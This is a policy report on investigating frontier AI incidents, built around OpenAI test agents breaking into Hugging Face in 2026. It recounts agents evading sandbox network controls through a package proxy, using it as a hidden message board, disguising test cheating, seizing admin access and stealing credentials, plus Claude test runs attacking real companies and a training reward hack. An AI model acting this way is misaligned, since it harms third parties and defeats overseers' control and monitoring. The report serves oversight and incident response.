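# Responding to a frontier AI incident when only the developer understands the system

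## What the developer holds that others do not

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The core of a model is a very large file of numbers, called the weights, which the company (the model's developer) produces through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many leading developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model. Their customers can send it text and receive text back, but they don't get the weights.

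Developers and customers also run models as agents, giving them tools such as a web browser or a command line and letting them act over many steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Hugging Face's engineers could rebuild their own servers, but they could not examine the agents, switch them off or look into how OpenAI had trained them. Officials and investigators responding to a frontier AI incident usually start from a similar position.

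### Where a frontier model runs

A developer that runs a model on its own computers sees the requests, can keep records of them, and can close an account or withdraw the model for everyone. Many of those requests come through other companies' products, such as coding tools and customer-service bots, which pass the user's text to the developer and display the reply. The user may not know which model wrote it. The company selling the product can disconnect the model but cannot alter it.

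When cloud companies resell a frontier model to their own customers, the developer may control less than people assume. The best public evidence comes from a lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic told the court that it has no visibility into its model Claude, and no "kill switch" for it, once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). In an earlier filing, quoted in AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic said that it cannot read the prompts and can update the model only if the government and its cloud provider approve. Anthropic had good reason to stress its lack of control, since the later filing tried to rebut the supply chain label, as Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* explains. Both filings concern military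 systems, and a developer may well see and control more when an ordinary business buys the same model through the same cloud company.

Developers use some models for their own research without releasing them, and one of these carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. CyberScoop reports that only a small number of OpenAI staff used it. Outsiders had no version of it to test, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover such a model.

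A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which changes the position so much that it gets its own treatment below.

### Misbehaviour and misuse

A model misbehaves when it does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from training in which an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in its testing interface, used it to reach the original software, copied that software into its answer and received a high reward.

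Misuse occurs when a person uses a working model to do harm. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) cites reports that attackers used Claude models in a cyber campaign in 2025. In that reported campaign, the models followed the attackers' instructions, and the problem was what the attackers wanted to do.

Misuse by a person and misbehaviour by a model need different remedies. When a person misuses a model, closing the account may end the incident, and the police have someone to look for. When a model misbehaves, there may be no culprit outside the developer, and the behaviour can return in any later run until the developer changes the model or the conditions it runs under. A victim often can't tell which has happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face contacted the FBI, as any company might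 after a break-in by human attackers, before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

### Access, knowledge and authority

Outsiders may lack access to the developer's material, the knowledge to interpret it, or the authority to act on it. Solving one of these problems does little to solve the others.

The developer has access to the weights, the logs, the training data and the raw chains of thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, and developers often hide the raw version from users. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sorts the information it handles into four levels of sensitivity. The lowest level is published results, and the second is unpublished work on public models. The third covers results from private models, hidden chains of thought and the keys that give access to either. The highest is a company's most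 sensitive business information, including architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Nearly everything an incident investigator wants is in the top two levels.

METR has also listed what outside investigators of misbehaviour would need, according to The Decoder's summary. They should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They should have either complete transcripts (records of each agent's run, with its actions and written reasoning) or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident. They should also be able to interview staff and run automated searches over the training data, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred in training. For the deepest work, METR would add ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. An outsider could hardly run these tests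 without the developer's data and computers.

Outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack had much less than this, though more than they could have obtained without OpenAI's cooperation. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and OpenAI staff answered their questions. They could not run the internal model, which accounted for roughly 95 percent of the agents in the attack. Forum readers called this one of the report's main weaknesses.

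Knowledge is harder to hand over than files because much of it is in people's heads. In the same investigation, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which a model proves its success by retrieving a piece of data known as a flag. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the hacking. They went to great lengths to disguise this because the published ExploitGym paper had led them to expect a scorer that would check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier. An investigator with every transcript and the public paper, but nobody at OpenAI to ask, would have wrongly thought the disguise was needed. The investigators also had smaller misunderstandings. For example, they took a label in the agents' messages for the phase of a project, and learned only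 on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

Authority is the power to halt a run or withdraw a model. After the attack, OpenAI blocked the evaluation, shut down the family of internal models and locked up the weights. According to its technical report, it decides workload by workload whether to restart them. OpenAI still had to clarify who inside the company could pause activity and approve restoration, according to the same report, which was published more than a month after the attack.

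Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate a frontier AI incident. As far as they know, everyone who examined this one did so with OpenAI's consent. US lawmakers have proposed a Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Rep. Lieu's office. Such a law would give an agency only authority, so without the model's logs or anyone who could read them, the agency would still need the developer to tell it when to halt a model and whether the halt had worked.

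In the Pentagon dispute, by contrast, Anthropic's staff know better than anyone how Claude works but cannot see what the Pentagon's copy is doing or turn it off, if the company's court filings are accurate.

### The six tasks of a response

Responding to an incident starts with noticing that something is wrong and tracing it to a particular model and, if possible, a particular run or account. The next step is to stop it, usually before anyone knows the cause. The remaining steps are to diagnose the problem, repair it, and certify that it is safe to resume.

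Noticing and tracing are separate tasks because a victim can often notice an incident without being able to trace it. Repair is divided between the victim, which fixes its own systems, and the developer. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face closed the holes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. Only OpenAI could change the model's training or the test environment that failed to contain it. Responders most easily skip certifying because it can look like the end of the repair, but it is a separate judgement and someone has to be responsible for it. OpenAI has two bodies of its own, a group of senior safety staff that makes recommendations to the company's leadership and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees them.

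Who can do each task depends on where the model runs.

| Task | Internal model | Model served by the developer | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer; outsiders only when the effects reach them | The developer, users and victims | Victims and whoever runs the copy; nobody sees all use |
| Trace | The developer, from its logs; a victim can supply part of the trail | The developer, by matching accounts to logs; a reseller or customer if it holds the logs | Whoever runs the copy; others need the operator's machines or ordinary police work |
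| Stop | The developer | The developer; a reseller or customer can cut off its own service | Each operator, for its own copy; nobody for all copies |
| Diagnose | The developer; outsiders by invitation | The developer; outsiders can test how the model behaves but cannot inspect its training | Anyone can run and inspect the model; the training data may stay with the developer |
| Repair | The developer fixes the model, victims their own systems | The same, and the developer's fix reaches everyone it serves | Anyone can fix their own copy; the developer can publish a new version but cannot replace the old one |
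| Certify | The developer | The developer; outsiders can test the version it puts back into service | Each operator, for itself |

The middle column assumes that the developer runs the model on its own servers. If a cloud company or a government runs it instead, the power to stop it may pass to them, as Anthropic says it has at the Pentagon, while most of the diagnostic work stays with the developer. An investigator should therefore find out early who is running the model.

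### Public weights: open to study, impossible to recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders gain most of the access they otherwise lack. They can run the model as often as they like, try to reproduce the behaviour, examine the model's internals as it runs, and alter it to see what changes. No company can refuse them or monitor what they do. Hugging Face benefited from this during its own response. The Record reports that its security team first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of attack code. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own hardware and used it to rebuild a timeline of around 17,600 logged events. The logs, which included stolen credentials, never left the company.

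Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The developer can take the file off its own website, but it has no access to the downloaded copies and often no list of who has them. If a dangerous flaw turns up, the developer can warn users and publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one, including anyone who wants to exploit the flaw, will keep it.

OpenAI could withdraw its internal model because it controlled the storage holding the copies. OpenAI (2026) said that after the attack it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model from research access. This was sensible containment, but it also shut out the people trying to understand the model. METR's team could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. A developer that keeps its weights closed can recall a model and decide whether anyone may study it afterwards. It loses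 both powers if it publishes the weights. Investigators would still depend on others for some information, because the weights contain no log of what a given copy did and the developer may keep its training data and its staff's experience to itself.

### The supply of outside expertise

Even when a developer is willing to give outsiders access, few people are ready to investigate. METR says it raised commitments of around $71 million over the six months to August 2026, but that money covers all of its work, of which investigating incidents is one part. Its six days at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. METR found these agents often unreliable and inclined to side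 with the agents whose transcripts they were reading.

If models advance faster than outside expertise, the same few outsiders will have more material to read after each incident, and it will be less familiar to them. They will rely more on AI systems to read it, and the company under investigation may have built those systems. The developer could then remain the only party able to judge its own explanation, even where the law has given outsiders the documents and the power to act.

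## Noticing an incident and tracing it to a model

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its servers. By then, OpenAI's staff had noticed three times that agents in the company's tests were getting around its network controls. Nobody connected the break-in to those agents until July 20. The dates here come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and Hugging Face's timeline of July 27. Clock times are in UTC.

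### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and denied many of them internet access. It connected the sandboxes to Artifactory, a program that fetches and stores software packages, so that the agents could install software. On May 12 an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

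The next warning came on June 27, when a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. According to OpenAI, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to probe computers, so the scanning alone might have looked normal. The messages were harder to explain, because OpenAI had not meant these agents to communicate. Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory on June 26, but responders found evidence of this only on July 5.

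OpenAI noticed the incident because the agents overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage found an administrator account that no employee had created and scripts that let the agents run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running early on July 6. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

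OpenAI had closed the hole the agents used, but it restarted the tests without dealing with the behaviour that had led them to look for one. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect, and the agents started a new one on July 8. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the board or see why it mattered, although responders had linked it to the test eight days earlier. The company now accepts that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

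Different people at OpenAI handled the three warnings, and nobody connected them in time. An outside body might have done so if it had received the alerts, but the tests were internal, and nobody outside OpenAI knew to ask.

### What Hugging Face could see

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's timeline, which begins at 02:28 on July 9. The agents spent the next two days mostly outside Hugging Face. They took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On July 11 they got into Hugging Face's production servers, first extracting data and later running their own commands. By July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut their network access on July 13, and the last action it recovered was at 14:14 that day.

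Reports of the attack's length vary because of those two days on other companies' systems. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face corrected its wording to say that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, with about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. The two companies' records also differ on when the agents took over the outside sandbox. Hugging Face dates the first command they ran there with full control to 04:01 on July 9, while OpenAI's first confirmed entry for running code there is at 08:30. Investigators matching the two sets of logs would need to resolve this difference before relying on the order of events.

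Hugging Face noticed the attack without OpenAI's help, though it could have noticed sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credits an AI system that reads security alerts and looks for connections between them. noze's later *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several layers of the company's defences produced signals during the attack, but that the alerts were not given enough priority. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each of the agents' early probes was too minor on its own to trigger an escalation. The agents had entered Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday, and the company's notice said that urgent alerts would now reach a responder within minutes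 on any day of the week.

By noze's daily totals, about 4,900 of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face reconstructed took place on July 9 and 10, before the agents entered its production servers. Hugging Face could recover so much because it retrieved some of the agents' own logs from the outside sandbox while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them to its platform logs. Victims can't count on getting an attacker's logs.

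Finding out what the agents had stolen also took work, because they had disguised much of their traffic. noze says that a plain search of the logs turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Hugging Face found the rest after working out the disguise. The list of stolen credentials was useful for deciding which ones to replace, and it also turned out to be the evidence that identified OpenAI.

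By July 16 Hugging Face knew that its attacker was a system of AI agents, spread across many short-lived sandboxes and apparently built on a tool for security research. It did not know which model was behind them. In its notice, it said the model could be a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight one with no restrictions. In fact, OpenAI had switched off or reduced the safeguards itself for a test. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement could not have named a suspect. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Between July 16 and July 20, nobody could have confidently told the public that it hadn't come from one.

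### Matching the credentials

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this contact under July 16, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.) The agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board inside OpenAI's systems six days before this contact. If Hugging Face had shared its list of stolen credentials when OpenAI made contact, and OpenAI had searched for them, they might have found the match three days earlier.

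OpenAI's own investigation began with an alert at 12:03 on July 19, which flagged unusual use of Artifactory accounts. The agents that triggered it were attacking OpenAI's own network, activity that OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The discovery therefore came from an alert about separate activity, and if the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have had no reason to investigate. While responders worked on the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it. At 17:37 responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs.

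On July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident. In its investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. Hugging Face knew which credentials the attacker had taken, and OpenAI knew that its agents had them.

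OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and made a public statement on July 21. Until then, the public knew only what Hugging Face had disclosed. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described an autonomous agent system without naming a model or a developer.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees unauthorised internet access, around May 26 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | About 55 days |
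| Alert inside OpenAI, June 27 | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers, July 11 | 14 days |
| OpenAI finds Artifactory compromised, July 5 | OpenAI resumes hacking tests, July 7 | 2 days |
| Agents first extract data from Hugging Face's servers, July 11, 04:38 | Last recovered action, July 13, 14:14 | 57 hours 36 minutes |
| Last recovered action, July 13, 14:14 | Alert inside OpenAI, July 19, 12:03 | 5 days 22 hours |
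| Alert inside OpenAI, July 19, 12:03 | OpenAI begins stopping the runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Hugging Face announces the attack, July 16 | OpenAI links its agents to it, July 20 | 4 days |
| OpenAI links its agents to the attack, July 20 | OpenAI's public statement, July 21 | 1 day |

The longest delays came before anyone outside OpenAI was involved. Once OpenAI was looking at the right files, it found the match in about a day. June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, as did most of the agents' time inside Hugging Face. Whoever is on call may therefore have to judge such a warning, and that person needs to know what earlier teams have seen and have the authority to stop a run.

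Tracing the attack to a company was quicker than tracing it to particular models. In its July 21 statement, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it described the second as an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had left open whether other models were involved, and that OpenAI still had not said when it realised its models were responsible. The August report gave that date and described how the agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private data.

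Hugging Face's timeline refers to the attacker as a single agent. Its logs showed commands arriving but not which model had issued them, because agents running on both models shared a message board and the stolen credentials posted there. Only OpenAI had records linking each command to a model, and the METR and Redwood investigators later worked from those records.

### Searching old records

OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic to check its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts that suggested Claude had got online. By the next day it had identified three incidents, each involving a different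 organisation. It notified the organisations on July 27.

All three incidents began in test environments run by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic evaluate its models. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude attacked a real company whose name matched a fictional target in the test. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, it published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry of Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third incident, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

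The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*). The earliest incidents dated from April, at least twelve weeks before Anthropic found them. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but nobody learned from this that an AI model had written it during a test.

A developer can search months of test records in a couple of days if it has kept them and knows what to look for. Anthropic had neither looked closely enough at its transcripts nor monitored the tests in real time, and it acknowledges that doing either could have helped it find the problem sooner. Axios reports that Meta has also disclosed cases in which its models hacked real systems during testing. Developers now have good reason to search their records whenever a competitor discloses an incident, and governments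 have good reason to ask them to.

Such a search is hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic decided which runs to include and what counted as unauthorised access. It reviewed a large number of runs, but that is little evidence of how many incidents the search might have missed. Anthropic said it was discussing with METR an independent review that would include access to all the transcripts. An outside reviewer could rerun the search on a sample, or plant known examples to see whether the search finds them.

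### When only the developer saw the attack

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that had misused Claude. It had found the campaign in its own records of how people were using the model. Anthropic concluded that the group responsible, which it called GTG-1002, worked for the Chinese state. An unsigned wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*, summarises the campaign as reconnaissance and intrusion against about 30 targets using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

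Security researchers complained that Anthropic had given outsiders too little to check these claims. Its public report named no victims and left out indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as server addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can use to search their own logs for the same attacker. Anthropic had reason to protect the victims' names, but security companies routinely publish indicators without naming anyone. Without indicators, the public had only Anthropic's word for how much Claude had done and who had directed it.

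Anthropic's conclusions may well have been right. Its records would have shown what the attackers asked Claude to do, which no victim could have seen. But they might not have shown what happened on the victims' systems, and a model's reports of success can be false. An agency could have tested the account by privately asking Anthropic for the targets' names and comparing its records with the targets' logs. In the Hugging Face case, that comparison happened almost by accident, when two companies discussed the same credentials.

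Outsiders can sometimes trace an attack without the developer if they obtain the attacker's files. According to the same wiki entry, the security company Gambit Security recovered an attacker's files and reconstructed a campaign of about seven weeks against nine Mexican government targets. The files showed one operator using two AI platforms. The entry is weak evidence for the details, but recovering an attacker's files is a familiar part of police and forensic work.

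### What to ask for first

A victim's own logs can usually show when an attacker got in, what it took, and which outside accounts and machines it used. They may also show that the attacker was an AI agent. SANS says that Hugging Face's responders had to sort through events cluttered with the agents' monologues and code from benchmarks. The choice of targets can also be a clue. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar hacking test.

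A government can collect such evidence from several victims and ask cloud companies who owned the accounts involved. In July those records would have led first to innocent people, because the agents were using a Modal customer's sandbox and other people's leaked credentials. Connection logs might then have pointed to OpenAI's network. Investigators would still have needed OpenAI to tell them which model was responsible, whether anyone had directed it, whether it was still running and who else it had attacked.

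If the model is unknown, an agency or victim should put the following requests to every developer whose models could plausibly have carried out the attack:

1. **Search for these identifiers.** The request should list the stolen credentials, once the victim has revoked them, along with the outside accounts, network names and times involved. It should ask the developer to search its internal tests and training runs as well as its customers' accounts, because a search of customer accounts alone would have missed the Hugging Face attack. A developer that finds no match should say which records it searched and how far back they go.
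2. **Tell us whether it is still happening.** When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, its agents were still active, and two days later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.
3. **Preserve the evidence before cleaning up.** This means the transcripts, the network logs, the contents of any shared storage and the exact version of the model. OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage on July 5, but a less careful team could have wiped the agents' messages when it rebuilt the service. By late August state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents, according to Axios, more than a month after the attack.
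4. **Identify the model, the run or account, and any other victims.** The same files that identify one victim may contain credentials belonging to others. By July 28 OpenAI had found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack.

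## Reporting to governments and warning those affected

A government can make those requests of a developer only once it knows about an incident. Reporting laws are supposed to make developers report incidents without being asked. California and the European Union already had such laws when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is doubtful whether any of these laws would have required OpenAI to report the attack, and none requires a developer to warn the people its model has harmed.

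### What the laws require

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state about any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or copies them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
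2. A catastrophic risk comes to pass and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping someone make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.
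3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception doesn't count if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is close to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For someone handling an incident, the main difference is that New York allows 72 hours for a report, while California allows 15 days.

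Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this category. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no number of days for reporting. The deadlines are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers sign to show how they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3 does not list.

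| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Code's deadlines apply to its signatories |
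| Trigger | One of the four critical safety incidents above | Nearly the same four events | A serious incident under Article 3; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| To whom | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; if life is in danger, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
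| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, whether it involved internal use of a model | The same four items | Act: relevant information and possible corrective measures. Code: also the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model, the response and the root cause |
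| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law; officials may pass reports to other parts of government | Agencies may withhold trade secrets; the office publishes annual reports from 2028 | Officials must protect trade secrets and confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, for large developers | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

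The reports required in the two American states can be very short. A developer doesn't have to name the victims, attach logs or explain what it has done about the problem, so an agency would have to ask for most of what it needs. The state laws do cover internal models. The law firm Sidley notes that large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

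The fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing old agent runs for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. California's maximum fine equals about two days of that spending.

### Would the July attack have counted?

California law probably did not require the developer to report the attack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover it, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. No public account mentions a death or an injury, which rules out the first and third kinds of event. The second doesn't fit either, because no public account puts the damage near $1 billion.

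The fourth kind of event is harder to dismiss. The agents disguised their cheating and took administrator control of Artifactory, part of OpenAI's limits on their internet access. They did this during an evaluation, but nobody at OpenAI designed ExploitGym to find out whether agents would deceive the company. The exception for evaluations therefore looks too narrow to excuse the company. (A summary of the New York act on Kris Yotam's wiki's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* has the looser phrase "outside of an evaluation context". Read that way, the exception might cover anything that happens during a test.)

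It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Unsupervised agents carried out a cyberattack after escaping their developer's control, which matches two of the three routes in the law's definition. But the risk must be one of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could fairly answer that agents stealing the answers to a test had shown nothing on that scale. A regulator could reply that the same skills would have done so if aimed at a hospital or a power company. Neither could settle this without evidence about what the model can do, and OpenAI has most of that evidence.

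A month after the July attack, OpenAI asked California to widen the law's reporting trigger to cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls during training or evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The attack would have qualified under that wording without anyone having to estimate catastrophic risk.

The European rules fit better. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the Code. A break-in at another company's production servers is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading. Article 3 is less helpful, since it would have required OpenAI to report serious harm to property or an infringement of rights, which the agents may have caused by copying private data.

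The EU's AI Act may not apply to a model that is still being tested. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Legal specialists therefore doubt that it covers these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A Commission official disagreed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

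That position makes sense as policy, because the exclusion exists to protect research in a laboratory and the agents had left the laboratory. A court may still reject it, because OpenAI could point out that it never placed its internal prototype on any market. OpenAI's argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not describe as a pre-release model. The Code also commits its signatories to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life. In July the dispute would have had little practical effect, since the Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2.

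If the incident did qualify, the deadline would depend on when OpenAI discovered it. That date is July 20 if the incident is the attack on Hugging Face. But a regulator could treat what OpenAI's staff found on June 27 and July 5 as separate incidents, each with its own deadline.

| Day of discovery | New York: 72 hours | EU Code, cybersecurity breach: 5 days | California: 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
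| June 27: agents found moving through OpenAI's network | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| July 5: Artifactory found compromised | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 20: agents linked to Hugging Face | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

The New York column is hypothetical. A report under the Code about the Artifactory takeover would have been due the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production servers, and a report under California law about the June 27 discovery would have been due the day after they entered. Even a prompt report would have helped only if someone at the agency had understood it and could have acted on it within days.

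### What the European Commission learned

Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to a Reuters report carried by ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). It is not publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report in California. The law keeps such reports out of the public record, so the absence of a published one is not evidence either way.

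On August 29 the Commission used its new powers for the first time, sending two sets of information requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One asked developers of advanced models about safety and security, including how outside experts had evaluated the models and how the companies monitored them after release. The other, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests rest on Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents and other information to check compliance. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

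The August requests covered safeguards in general. The Commission did not ask OpenAI and Anthropic detailed questions about the incidents until November 6, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. (Punto Informatico says an earlier request to the two companies, which the Commission confirmed in October, was about the incidents, but the subjects it lists are those of the August requests.) Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press.

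This was more than three months after the attack, in the jurisdiction with the broadest reporting rules and the strongest powers to ask questions. Each report described one incident, and the Commission could not tell how many others had occurred. Virkkunen suggested that the companies sometimes did not know either.

### Who decides that an incident is reportable

All of these duties depend on the developer's staff noticing the behaviour, judging how serious it is and comparing it with the legal definition. If they decide that it does not meet that definition, they send no report and the regulator has nothing to review.

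In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed OpenAI employees claimed that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

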